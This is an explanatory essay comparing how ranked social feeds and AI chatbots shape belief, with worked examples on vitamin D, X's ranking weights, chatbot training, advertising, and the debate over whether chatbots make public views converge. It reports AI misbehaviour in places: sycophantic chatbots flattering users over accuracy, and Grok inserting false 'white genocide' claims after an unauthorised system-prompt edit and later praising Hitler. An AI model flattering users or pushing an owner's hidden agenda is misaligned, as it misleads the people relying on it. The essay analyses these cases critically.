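# How conversational AI changes belief formation compared with ranked content feeds

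## How a feed and a chatbot each put information in front of a person

A ranked feed is a stream of existing posts that an algorithm selects and orders for each user. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X all show users one when they open the app or site. A chatbot is a product in which a language model, a program trained to continue text, writes replies to a user's messages in real time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Many people now learn about politics, medicine and the news through both feeds and chatbots.

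A feed's software selects from what other people have written, while a chatbot's software writes the text itself. When a chatbot writes about a disputed question, its text has to take a position on what the evidence shows, even if that position is that nobody knows. Researchers have begun to ask how this difference affects belief formation, the process by which a person meets a claim, judges its source and comes to hold, drop or revise a view. Critics of feeds have mostly feared that they split the public into hostile camps. Some fear that chatbots will deepen that split, while others fear the opposite, that the public will take its opinions from a handful of models. Both fears depend on details of how the systems work.

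The disputed claim that vitamin D pills prevent colds can serve as an example for both the feed and the chatbot. Suppose some trials find a small benefit and others find none. The posts, percentages and answers below are made up, but the weights in the feed's formula are real.

### Inside a ranked feed

A platform cannot score every post each time someone opens the app, so its software first selects a set of candidates, usually a few hundred, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2023 guide *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. This step can be crude because it doesn't have to rank the posts.

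Outsiders can describe X in more detail than any other platform. In August 2026 it published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, including the weight given to each signal, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Nobody outside the company can confirm that the published code is exactly what runs. X gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a worldwide pool of posts by everyone else. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, puts the total at a few thousand per request.

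Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate post in ways such as liking, replying to, sharing or reporting it. It bases these estimates on how similar users reacted to similar posts. Age, language and the accounts a person follows all help identify similar users, but past behaviour matters most because there is so much of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

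The software then adds the predictions up into a score:

score(user, post) = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + … + wₖ × P(actionₖ)

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on seeing the post. Each w is a weight the company sets, positive for actions it wants and negative for actions it does not. Here are three posts about vitamin D, scored with four of the weights JOPR found in X's August code. The real formula has many more terms.

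| Fictitious post | Like (weight 0.5) | Reply (5) | Copy link (20) | Report (−234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger: vitamin D stops colds and doctors are hiding it | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.0158 |
| A friend's photo of a pill bottle: "no colds since October" | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0% | 0.0100 |
| A doctor's thread on why the trials disagree | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.015% | 0% | 0.0070 |

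The stranger's score is 0.5 × 0.003 + 5 × 0.003 + 20 × 0.0002 − 234 × 0.00002. Nearly all of it comes from replies, and the formula counts a furious reply the same as a grateful one. If X weighted replies the same as likes, the stranger's post would drop to 0.0023 and rank last.

This is roughly what went wrong on X. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait. To fix this, X favoured replies between friends. Bier called the change a fifteenfold boost, but JOPR found that the code adds 15 points, which raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 when two people follow each other. With a reply weight of 20, the friend's pill bottle post scores 0.025 and moves to the top, while the doctor's post stays last.

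JOPR explains that the weights multiply forecasts of what one viewer will do, not counts of the likes or reports a post has already received. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be huge to have any effect. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

After the sum, X adjusts the scores. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which lowers the vitamin D conspiracy post to 0.0119, still above the doctor's post. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, so that one prolific account can't fill the screen. Another step spreads out similar posts. The system then picks 50 posts, checks whether each is fit to show, and displays 35.

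Whatever the user does next becomes training data. If she replies to the stranger, the model learns that people like her reply to posts like that. If she scrolls past the doctor, the model learns from that too, but people pay more attention to posts near the top, so engineers have to separate the effect of her taste from that of the post's position. The predictions are not very accurate for any one person. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. The guide argues that these systems are powerful in the aggregate, at predicting what will become popular with large numbers of people or with a receptive niche.

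Other platforms use the same method with different actions. YouTube predicts how long a person will watch. Before 2012 it predicted clicks, which led many uploaders to use lurid thumbnails. Facebook weighs likes, reactions, reshares and comments, and TikTok also weighs play time.

The weights also change a lot, so an experiment on "the X algorithm" tests only the version in use that month. In the formula Twitter released in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. The company also appeared to ignore how long people lingered over a post, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. The 2026 code gives a post a small credit for every second a person spends on it. Since August, the weight on a like has reached 0.708 and the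 penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" has grown from 43.2 to 55.72, according to the commentator Peter Mick's AI-assisted reading of the code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

### Inside a chatbot

A chatbot produces text with a language model instead of sorting existing posts as a feed does. The model is a very large set of numbers. In pretraining, developers adjust those numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. To predict what comes after "vitamin D reduces the risk of", the model has to learn what people tend to write about vitamin D, and in what tone. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, describes the result as a compression of the regularities in language, in which the distance between two concepts reflects how people have used them together.

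A model at this stage will continue a supplement advert as readily as a medical textbook. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on examples of good answers and then on human preferences. In the classic method, raters pick the better of two answers to the same question. A separate model learns to predict their picks, and developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with that model. Companies now also use AI models to rate answers against written principles. Jansson treats these procedures as filters that steer the model towards some kinds of text it could write and away from others. This training is largely why chatbots mention trials, hedge and suggest seeing a doctor.

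All of that happens before the user types anything. When she sends a question, the product assembles one long text, called the context, and gives it to the model. The context starts with a system prompt, which is the company's standing instructions on how the model should respond and what it should not do. If the product has a memory feature, it also adds notes from her earlier conversations. The conversation so far comes last, ending with her question.

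For many questions the product also searches the web and adds passages from the pages it finds to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, a magazine report with figures from 2025, explains that this lets a model draw on information from outside its training data, which matters for anything recent. The chatbot's answer therefore often depends on a conventional ranking of web pages, which selects the five or ten pages that the model will read.

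Then the model writes. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | context, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model is asked "Do vitamin D pills prevent colds?" and gives the opening word "Maybe" a probability of 0.5, then "slightly" 0.4, then a full stop 0.6. The chance that it answers exactly "Maybe slightly." is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.12. Real answers are hundreds of tokens long, and many current models write out reasoning first, but the arithmetic is the same.

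The probability of each token in the answer depends on the context. The question "*Why* do vitamin D pills prevent colds?" presupposes that they do, which can change each of these probabilities. So can a remembered note that the user sells supplements. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, two people who type identical questions may still get answers that differ in wording and occasionally in substance.

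### Vitamin D, twice

A woman opens X at lunch. She has not asked about colds, but she sees her friend's post showing a pill bottle, with likes from people she knows. Below it is the stranger's post, with a long argument in the replies. The doctor's thread is further down, and she may never scroll to it. The feed shows her separate authors, with names and follower counts, who visibly disagree.

That evening she asks a chatbot whether vitamin D prevents colds. The product fetches five pages, including a review of the trials and a page from a pill manufacturer. The model then writes a 150-word answer, with links at the bottom, saying that the benefit is small at best and probably limited to people who are low in vitamin D. The answer reduces the disagreement between the five pages to the word "probably". She writes back that her friend has not had a cold since October, and the chatbot's next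 reply addresses the friend's experience.

| | Ranked feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the words | Other users, publishers, advertisers | The model |
| Who starts | The platform, as soon as the app opens | Usually the user, with a question |
| Rival sources | Separate posts under their own names, if they rank high enough | Blended into one text, sometimes with links |
| Social cues | Likes, replies, follower counts, friends' names | None from other people; a fluent, attentive tone |
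| Main target of optimisation | Predicted engagement | Raters' preferences between answers |
| Basis of personalisation | The user's past behaviour and that of similar users | The wording of the question, the conversation, stored memory |

The rows on authorship and rival sources probably matter most for belief. Jansson describes two ways people screen what they hear. If they know enough, they check whether the content fits with their other beliefs. If they don't, they ask whether they share the source's outlook and judgement. Most people cannot evaluate a vitamin D trial, so they judge the source. In Jansson's account, recommendation by similarity between users automates this, since the algorithm in effect determines whom to trust. But the woman looking at her feed at lunch can still decide that her friend is gullible and the stranger is a crank. In the evening, she has mainly the chatbot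 to judge, unless she opens the links.

The row on optimisation doesn't show that both kinds of company want to give people something good and measure it by a proxy. For feeds, there is data on the gap between the two. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a study of 715 X users who filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic human values. The researchers compared each person's answers with the posts in two feeds, one drawn from accounts the person follows and the other ranked by the algorithm. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with the person's values than posts that matched them. People reply to posts that annoy them, and the algorithm treats those replies as a sign of interest.

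Chatbot training uses raters' preferences as a stand-in for answer quality, but raters can prefer an answer because it is pleasant. The resulting fault is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. So feeds may err towards posts that provoke the user, and chatbots towards answers that please them. This is a guess based on the design of the two systems, and measurements of real chatbots are needed to show how often it happens.

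### Search engines, summaries and hybrids

Search engines sit between the two. The user starts with a question, as with a chatbot, and gets other people's pages in ranked order, as with a feed. The user then has to combine the information from those pages. With an AI search summary, a language model does this by writing an answer from the retrieved pages, which the search company shows above the list of links or in place of it. Google launched its summaries, called AI Overviews, in May 2024. A year later they appeared on nearly 20% of Google queries, up from 6% in January 2025, according to figures from the marketing company Semrush quoted in Communications of the ACM.

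The summary links to its sources, but people rarely click the links. The same report cites a Pew Research Center study in which 1% of Google users who saw an AI Overview clicked on a link inside it, and 26% ended their browsing session after reading the page. For most readers, a summary with links works much like a summary without them. A person who wants to see the disagreement over vitamin D has to look for it, though it is available on the same screen.

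Companies are also merging feeds and chatbots. Esade's *The battle for our attention and the risk of the ‘filter bubble’* reports on a talk by Marc Torrens, who teaches at the business school and expects chatbots to become a conversational layer on top of existing recommendation systems. The recommendation system would still choose what to show, and the language model would present it in conversation. Torrens sees a risk that this will make a narrow selection more persuasive, but also a chance for designers to add context and unfamiliar views. X, meanwhile, ranks its feed with a model based on Grok, the language model behind its chatbot. A clean contrast between feeds and chatbots describes the products of the early 2020s better than those of 2026, so it is worth checking which mixture the participants in any given study used.

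### Bubbles, chambers and three things to measure

Much of the debate relies on a few terms that people use loosely. A filter bubble, a term popularised by the activist Eli Pariser, is the narrowed view of the world that a person gets when an algorithm keeps showing them what suits them. An echo chamber is a setting in which people hear their own views repeated and learn to distrust outside sources. Some writers leave out the distrust; Jansson, for example, uses the term for any environment in which a person meets only opinions like their own. Including distrust in the definition is useful because the remedies differ. Showing the doctor's thread to someone in a filter bubble might help because she has not seen it, but it could make things worse for someone in an echo chamber who already believes that doctors are part of the deception.

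Affective polarisation means dislike and distrust of people who support the other political side, rather than disagreement about policy. Two neighbours can want the same health budget and still distrust each other because they support different parties.

The Stanford result fits badly with the simple version of the filter bubble, since the ranking on X favoured posts that clashed with the user's values. It does not show how those posts affected users. Exposure is what reaches a person's screen, trust is how much credit the person gives the source, and change of belief is whether the person thinks something different afterwards. One can occur without the others. The woman at lunch saw the stranger's post, thought it was rubbish and did not change her mind. A log of her feed would record only that she saw it, and perhaps that she replied. Likewise, a count of the sources behind a chatbot's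 answers measures exposure, and a survey on whether people find chatbots reliable measures trust, but neither measures change of belief.

To measure how beliefs change, researchers usually need to run an experiment that randomly assigns people to different feeds or chatbots. People who choose to ask a chatbot about vitamin D differ from people who scroll a feed in age, schooling, curiosity and other ways. Random assignment evens out those differences on average, so a later gap between the groups comes from the system or from chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a gap chance alone is likely to produce.

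Studies cover different topics and use different scales, so researchers often divide the change by the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how widely the answers spread. The result is called a standardised effect. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 2.5 points is a standardised effect of 0.1.

People also do not always do what an experiment assigns them to do. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to use a chatbot for a month and only 600 ever open it. If the chatbot shifts those 600 by 5 points on average and the other 400 not at all, the average effect across everyone assigned is 3 points. This is called the intention-to-treat effect, and it understates the chatbot's effect on the people who used it. Researchers report it anyway because the 600 who used the chatbot probably differ from the 400 who did not, so comparing only the users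 with the control group would lose the benefit of random assignment.

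## Arguments over whether chatbots bring views together or drive them apart

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews divides communication technologies into diverging and converging media. Diverging media widen the range of ways people in a population see reality, usually by giving them access to more varied accounts of the world, while converging media narrow that range. Matthews classes social media as diverging and, with some hesitation, language models as converging.

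### Print, television and language models

The printing press is the classic example of a medium that drives views apart. It let Lutherans spread their ideas on a scale that earlier heretics never managed. It also let scholars compare texts side by side and see where they contradicted each other. Matthews, drawing on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, considers this second effect more fundamental. Social media is the modern example, since two members of the same family can get feeds that flatly contradict each other.

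American network television brought views together from the 1950s to the 1990s. There were three networks, and in the mid-1960s 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of their newscasts. With only three networks rather than dozens of channels, each had little to gain by being different, so their programmes came to resemble one another and relied on the same official sources. Viewers shared a picture of the world, but Matthews acknowledges that it left a lot out. In 1961, for example, CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South.

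*Are you there Grok?*, published in The Argument, reaches much the same conclusion about AI but describes how print also had centralising effects: London's English displaced other varieties, and modern states came to depend on cheap paper records. So whether a medium brings views together or drives them apart depends on the technology, but also on how many producers there are and what they gain by differing from one another.

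Matthews groups language models with television for several reasons. Companies pretrain them on very similar bodies of text. A model also starts out the same for everyone, whereas a feed is personal by design. And people often use chatbots to find information, a purpose that accounts for about half of ChatGPT use, according to an internal OpenAI study Matthews cites. His main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok answered that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives in the thread. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

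Matthews hesitates most over sycophancy, because a chatbot that endorses a user's delusions no longer gives that user the same picture it gives everyone else. He guesses that this happens to a minority of people, after very long conversations, and that the prospect of paying damages pushes companies to train chatbots not to do it, but he admits that he doesn't know.

Mild flattery from a chatbot would slow the convergence of users' views without reversing it, unless it also made them less willing to listen to anyone else. Suppose one neighbour is 80% sure that vitamin D prevents colds and another is 20% sure. A chatbot that doesn't flatter them tells both that the probability is 30%, and each moves a fifth of the way towards that answer. They end up at 70% and 22%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48. If the chatbot instead shifts its answer halfway towards each neighbour's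 view, it tells the believer 55% and the doubter 25%. They end up at 75% and 21%, a gap of 54 points. If it simply repeated each neighbour's view, the gap would stay at 60. The gap would widen only if the chatbot's answers were more extreme than the users' own views, as they are when a chatbot reinforces a delusion.

### Williams and the return of the experts

The philosopher Dan Williams builds on Matthews in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. A Financial Times analysis took up the same idea, and a Language Log blog post about that analysis, *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), dates Williams's essay to 3 March 2026.

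Williams (2025) argued in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* that social media had its main effect by removing gatekeepers, the editors and producers who used to decide which views got a public hearing. Most critics instead blame the algorithms. In Williams's account, social media mostly revealed opinions that many people already held, including some that educated elites find appalling. An extract in Public Seminar (2025) criticises the hope that a better algorithm or platform design would fix the problem.

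Williams now argues that language models have the opposite effect. They "technocratise" opinion, shifting influence back towards experts. Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* and several articles on the news site Hvylya quote Williams's essay at length. According to Hvylya, Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says that it rests mostly on his own heavy use of chatbots. He also expects only a marginal effect, and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would very likely do far more to reduce right-wing populism.

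Matthews is talking about how far apart people's beliefs are, while Williams is talking about whom they follow. People could converge on a popular myth without experts gaining any influence. Experts could also gain influence only among graduates, who already lean their way, which would widen the gap between graduates and everyone else.

Williams's prediction depends on the models learning from similar material that favours expert views, companies profiting from accuracy, and people accepting patient, polite explanations.

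### Similar training data

Companies train their models on much the same text. According to The Argument, the largest sources in a dataset used to train Google's T5 and Meta's Llama, both now old models, were Google Patents, Wikipedia, Scribd, The New York Times and the PLOS scientific journals. The few thousand researchers who build the leading models also move between the same companies. Later in training, developers adjust models to stay close to mainstream expert opinion. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek 15 questions in different languages, and all three tended to express liberal, secular values.

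This is decent evidence that the models have similar defaults, but weaker evidence that people receive similar answers, because a user can get the best case for almost any position by asking for it. The Argument replies in a footnote that a handful of companies would still control production, as publishers did with print. But a reader's beliefs depend on the text she reads, so opposing briefs from one model could divide people as much as pamphlets from different printers. Matthews's assumption that models treat everyone alike until they receive context is also weaker than it sounds, since a product with a memory feature supplies context before the user types anything.

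The shared default may also put some people off. In *Power to the laypeople!* (2026), the economist Lionel Page accepts that models can lean left on economics and liberal on culture, which he attributes partly to the educated professionals who wrote much of the training text. If conservatives come to see chatbots as they see The New York Times, many will look for a different chatbot.

The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) objects to both halves of the contrast. It argues that social media amplified polarisation without causing it, and that newspapers and television have done so more consistently. It also questions whether expert consensus is the same as moderate opinion. The two often differ. For instance, most economists oppose rent control, which is not the midpoint of public opinion.

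### Accuracy and advertising

Williams, as Roper quotes him, argues that AI companies hope to get rich by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, and that partisan or false output would spoil the product and expose them to lawsuits and bad publicity. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) likewise contrasts AI labs with social media companies, which earn money from attention.

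That contrast became less clear in February 2026, when OpenAI began showing ads to people on ChatGPT's free tier and its cheaper "Go" plan. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) describes a sponsored link at the bottom of the chat. OpenAI said it would match ads to the current conversation, past chats and past reactions to ads, so a person looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. It promised that advertisers would not see anyone's chats, but it reserved the right to add new ad formats, objectives and ways of buying. Battelle sees that reservation as a large loophole, and he compares the launch to the modest beginnings of advertising on Google and Facebook.

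OpenAI's advertising business has grown fast. By the end of August its revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early October the company added a visual format and more tools for measuring whether ads work (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the business reached 89 countries and had served more than 100,000 advertisers so far.

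EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes ChatGPT's replies and another picks the ads, so advertisers do not write the answers. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, looks up possible matches, and uses a language model to suggest candidate ads based on the chat. The process also includes an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

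If ads stay separate from answers, a meal-kit company cannot buy a favorable mention in the reply. But ads could still influence answers more slowly. A service funded by ads earns more when people come back often and talk for longer, so staff choosing between two versions of a model may come to prefer the one that keeps people chatting. Users can't see which measures staff use to choose. Subscriptions create a milder form of the same pressure, because a customer who is often contradicted may cancel. For now, OpenAI's ads bring in a billion dollars a year from more than a billion weekly users, or less than a dollar each, and the company also sells subscriptions, business products and developer access. Ads are therefore unlikely to have reshaped the answers already. The worry is that they will if they become the main source of income, as they did for Google and Facebook.

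The incentive argument has a problem even without ads. Companies profit from accuracy when customers can detect it. A programmer notices at once when code fails to run. Someone who asks whether immigration lowers wages can't check the answer that way, and may well judge it by how far it agrees with her. Lawsuits deter libel and dangerous medical advice, but nobody can sue over a slanted summary of tax policy. So companies have the strongest reason to be accurate on the questions that divide the public least.

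### Patience and courtesy

Chatbots can address a person's exact doubt without getting tired or condescending, as human experts sometimes do. Hvylya reports Williams's view that this makes chatbots better than experts at explaining, because people can learn from them without accepting a lower status. For example, a man who suspects that vaccines cause autism can ask repeatedly about the one study that bothers him without being sneered at.

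Williams cites experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories, so this premise has more direct support than the other two. But it does the least to support his conclusion, because patience and good manners would help a chatbot just as much if it were explaining a falsehood. Only the training and the incentives push the model towards expert opinion.

Page predicts that AI will weaken experts, which sounds like the reverse of Williams's view. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine against Covid-19 based on small, badly designed studies and told doubters that he was the scientist. Few viewers could check his work. Page says this gave Raoult "intellectual market power", the influence an expert gets because listeners can't compare his claims with anyone else's. Now viewers can ask a chatbot, which can explain the flaws in plain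 English. The two predictions are compatible if Page's is about individual experts and Williams's is about the profession, since the chatbot undercuts Raoult by passing on what most of his colleagues think.

### Grok and South Africa

Matthews is reassured that Grok does not simply repeat its owner's politics, but in May 2025 somebody at xAI tried to make it take a position. On 14 May, X users who had asked Grok about video games, baseball or the return of the HBO name started getting replies about the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide (Euronews, 2025). *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Andrew Thompson, 2025) describes a user who asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. Grok wrote an equivocal paragraph about Kennedy, then changed the subject and added that it was "instructed to accept white genocide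 as real".

Two days later, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. In a statement that IT-Online reproduces, the company said the change broke its policies and that it would publish Grok's prompts for public review. It had given a similar explanation for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025).

At xAI, one edit to the system prompt was enough to insert an opinion into the chatbot's answers, because the same prompt precedes every user's question. A newspaper owner who wanted to insert one opinion into every article would have to persuade or overrule many journalists. The more people rely on one model, the more people such an edit reaches, so convergence and central control increase together.

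People caught this edit because it was clumsy. The instruction affected replies about baseball, and the chatbot disclosed it. A subtler change limited to a few topics would be much harder to detect, so the known cases are probably the clumsy ones. In *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*, Matthew Kirschenbaum (2026) quotes the journalist Heather Bryant, who asks why anyone who has watched Grok's owners manipulate it would assume that other chatbots are immune. Kirschenbaum also worries that Grok's replies circulate on X as ordinary posts, which users can like and repost, so its owners can use both a feed and a chatbot.

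Optimists usually answer that steering a chatbot's politics doesn't work, but xAI's efforts with Grok look partly successful. In 2025 xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days the chatbot was praising Hitler and calling itself MechaHitler. The company withdrew many of the changes, and one analysis placed the next version, Grok 4, slightly to the left of Claude. The Argument tells this story as evidence that models are hard to steer, but it also mentions a New York Times analysis in which Grok had moved right on government and the economy while staying left on social questions. A shift on economics matters more for public opinion than a week-long scandal, even though it draws less attention.

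### Objections to convergence as a goal

Even if the optimists are right that chatbots draw people towards expert opinion, experts are sometimes wrong. Williams concedes this, according to Hvylya, along with the danger of having fewer competing views. People who all consult one model share its mistakes, whereas if they consulted different sources, some of their mistakes would cancel out and somebody would be likely to spot the error. Vox recalls that the television consensus helped the American government wage a war "in the name of lies". Williams would presumably answer that most people who leave the consensus today end up with quack science, which is a fair point about the average case but less reassuring about the rare case in which the dissenters are right.

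Experts also answer questions that their evidence does not settle. Reiner Grundmann, in *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them*, points out that scientists disagree with one another and that facts do not imply any particular action. Trials can show what vitamin D does to colds, but not whether a government should add it to milk, because that also depends on how one weighs cost, benefit and choice. A chatbot that answers both questions in the same tone can make a value judgement look like a finding.

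In an essay on AI and democratic publics for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han criticise much research on AI and democracy for treating politics as a search by reasonable individuals for the best answer. They think democracy depends on publics, groups of people who recognise a shared problem and organise to deal with it. Members bargain with one another and with rival groups for years, and they accept losing because they expect another chance to win.

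Their best example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organisation in Minnesota that includes 46 Islamic centres and other Muslim community organisations, 500 child-care centres, churches and a group based around Black barbershops. When the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights, in 2022, progressive Christians in ISAIAH were furious, while its Muslim coalition, the barbershops and some rural members supported the ruling. ISAIAH stayed together without anyone having to change their mind about abortion, because its leaders had spent years meeting and negotiating. In 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation with a one-vote majority in the state senate.

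A chatbot that privately brings each person to the same view of the facts would create none of those relationships. Shared facts are still useful, since ISAIAH's members presumably agreed on what the court had decided. But people could disagree less about facts and still be just as bad at governing together. Farrell and Han don't predict this. They acknowledge that models may guide people towards mainstream beliefs, and they call the effect on publics a subject for research.

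The third complaint is about the individual reader. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence. People who get a conclusion from a chatbot, instead of documents to judge, feel they know something without having evaluated the evidence for it. On this view, even an accurate answer does harm if the reader skips that evaluation.

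*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) makes a similar argument about a move from search engines to "oracles". According to the paper, people who rely on an oracle always have an explanation to hand and so think they understand, but they can no longer check how the system selected and weighed the evidence. It draws on older automation research, in which people checked less for themselves when a machine gave them confident recommendations, especially under time pressure.

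Neither paper reports an experiment on this point, and both seem to make the past look better than it was, since plenty of people read the top search result and stopped. A chatbot user can also ask for the best evidence against an answer, which a reader of web pages can't do. Chatbots sometimes decline to answer or say that the evidence is unclear, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues overstate their case when they write that models must always produce an answer and cannot suspend judgement. Still, the claim about readers does not depend on the claim about models. It could be true of people reading a printed encyclopaedia, and researchers can test it by asking people to explain and defend what a chatbot has just told them.

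### Witness, instrument or library

Most of what anyone knows comes from what other people say, which philosophers call testimony. They have long disagreed about when it is reasonable to accept it. David Hume thought we need evidence from experience that a kind of witness tends to be right. Thomas Reid thought we may believe what people tell us unless we have reason to doubt it, much as we trust our eyes. The dispute becomes practical with chatbots, because it isn't obvious that they give testimony at all.

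We judge a witness by whether she is in a position to know and whether she is being honest. Honesty matters because she has beliefs of her own and a reputation to lose if she misleads us. Gutoreva and colleagues describe the habits people use to make these judgments, such as remembering who said what and noticing when a speaker has a reason to deceive. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that a language model has beliefs, so in their view it can be neither honest nor dishonest, and it is a mistake to ask whether it deserves trust. Even if they are wrong, the usual signs of honesty reveal little about a chatbot, because it writes like a sincere and attentive person whether or not it is reliable. But anybody can cross-examine a chatbot, which is one feature it shares with a good witness.

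We can judge a chatbot as we judge a thermometer, by comparing its output with answers we already know to be right and then relying on it within the range we tested. This is close to Hume's position, and it avoids the debate about whether models are sincere or have beliefs. But a chatbot's accuracy on medicine is weak evidence of its accuracy on tax law, and companies change their chatbots without much notice. Worse, a chatbot's answers can depend on who is asking. If it tells people what they hope to hear, we can't rely on it even if it is right on average.

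A third kind of trust is the kind people place in a library. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that a language model is a social technology, a systematic way of reorganising relations among people, like a market or a bureaucracy. They argue that it connects the user with the many people who wrote its training text, though she thinks she is dealing with a machine. If so, believing a chatbot about vitamin D means believing some mixture of doctors, journalists and supplement sellers. That could be reasonable if the mixture is good, as it is reasonable to trust a well-chosen library. But a library book has its author's name on the cover, while tracing a chatbot's sentence back to its writers takes access to the model and its training text that ordinary users don't have. Links to web pages give people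 who open them some of this information about authorship.

For everyday factual questions, the comparison to an instrument is probably the most useful because it helps us see what to check. We can reasonably trust a chatbot when it has a good record on similar questions and gives the same substance to people who hope for different answers. Under the library comparison, it should also provide sources that the reader can inspect. The Grok episode shows that users also need a way to find out when the owner has changed the instructions, and someone to hold responsible, which neither comparison covers. Gutoreva and colleagues would also have systems communicate uncertainty, make it easy to compare sources and prompt users to verify answers when the stakes are high.

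### Where the two sides predict different things

Much of this dispute is about facts that researchers can check. In the table, the middle column follows Matthews and Williams, and the right-hand column collects the expectations of their critics, who don't all agree.

| Test | If chatbots bring views together | If they drive views apart, or agreement comes at a cost |
|---|---|---|
| People with opposite politics ask about the same disputed fact | They get the same substance, from different chatbots too | The answers shift towards what each person already thinks |
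| Conversations grow long, or the product remembers the user | The answers stay near the model's default | The answers drift towards the user's view and sometimes past it |
| Researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot for weeks | Supporters of rival parties move closer on matters of fact | The gap stays the same or widens |
| Researchers change the ranking of a feed | Attitudes barely move, because the algorithm was never the main cause (Williams's view) | Attitudes move noticeably |
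| People choose which chatbot to use | Left and right mostly use the same few models | Each side adopts models that suit its politics |
| Advertising becomes a larger share of income | Accuracy on political questions holds up | Answers become more flattering, or more likely to prolong the chat |
| People explain an issue after reading about it | Chatbot users know the evidence as well as people who compared several pages | Chatbot users feel as sure but can't defend the answer or spot its errors |
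| Factual disagreement falls | Dislike of the other party falls with it | The dislike remains, and so does the difficulty of compromise |

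## Mathematical models and simulations of shared beliefs

Suppose a thousand people want to know whether vitamin D pills prevent colds, and each asks a different adviser. The advisers work independently and each is right 60% of the time, so about 600 people get the right answer. If all thousand instead ask the same adviser, who is right 80% of the time, each person's chance of getting the right answer rises to 80%. But because everyone now hears the same answer, there is a 20% chance that all thousand are wrong.

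With independent advisers, the chance that all thousand are wrong is 0.4 to the power of 1,000, a decimal with nearly 400 zeros after the point. Even the chance that at least half are wrong is below one in a billion, so a majority vote would almost certainly be right. When everyone uses the shared adviser, a vote adds no information. Someone who only wants to know whether to buy the pills should still prefer the shared adviser, but a society that relies on people to notice one another's mistakes has more reason to be wary of it.

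In practice, different people's feeds are not independent, because popular posts reach millions of people at once. Suppose that on nine questions in ten, 63% of people get the right answer from their feeds, but on the tenth a false post spreads so widely that only 30% do. On average, about 60% of people are still right, but the majority is wrong on one question in ten.

People also copy one another. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older economic model in which diners decide one after another whether to try a restaurant. Each diner has a private tip and can see what earlier diners chose. Suppose the tips are right 70% of the time. Once the diners who went in outnumber those who stayed away by two, the next diner should go in regardless of her own tip, and so should everyone after her. Economists call this an information cascade, and it can also lead diners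 to stay away. The crowd settles on the wrong choice about 16% of the time, not far below the shared adviser's 20%.

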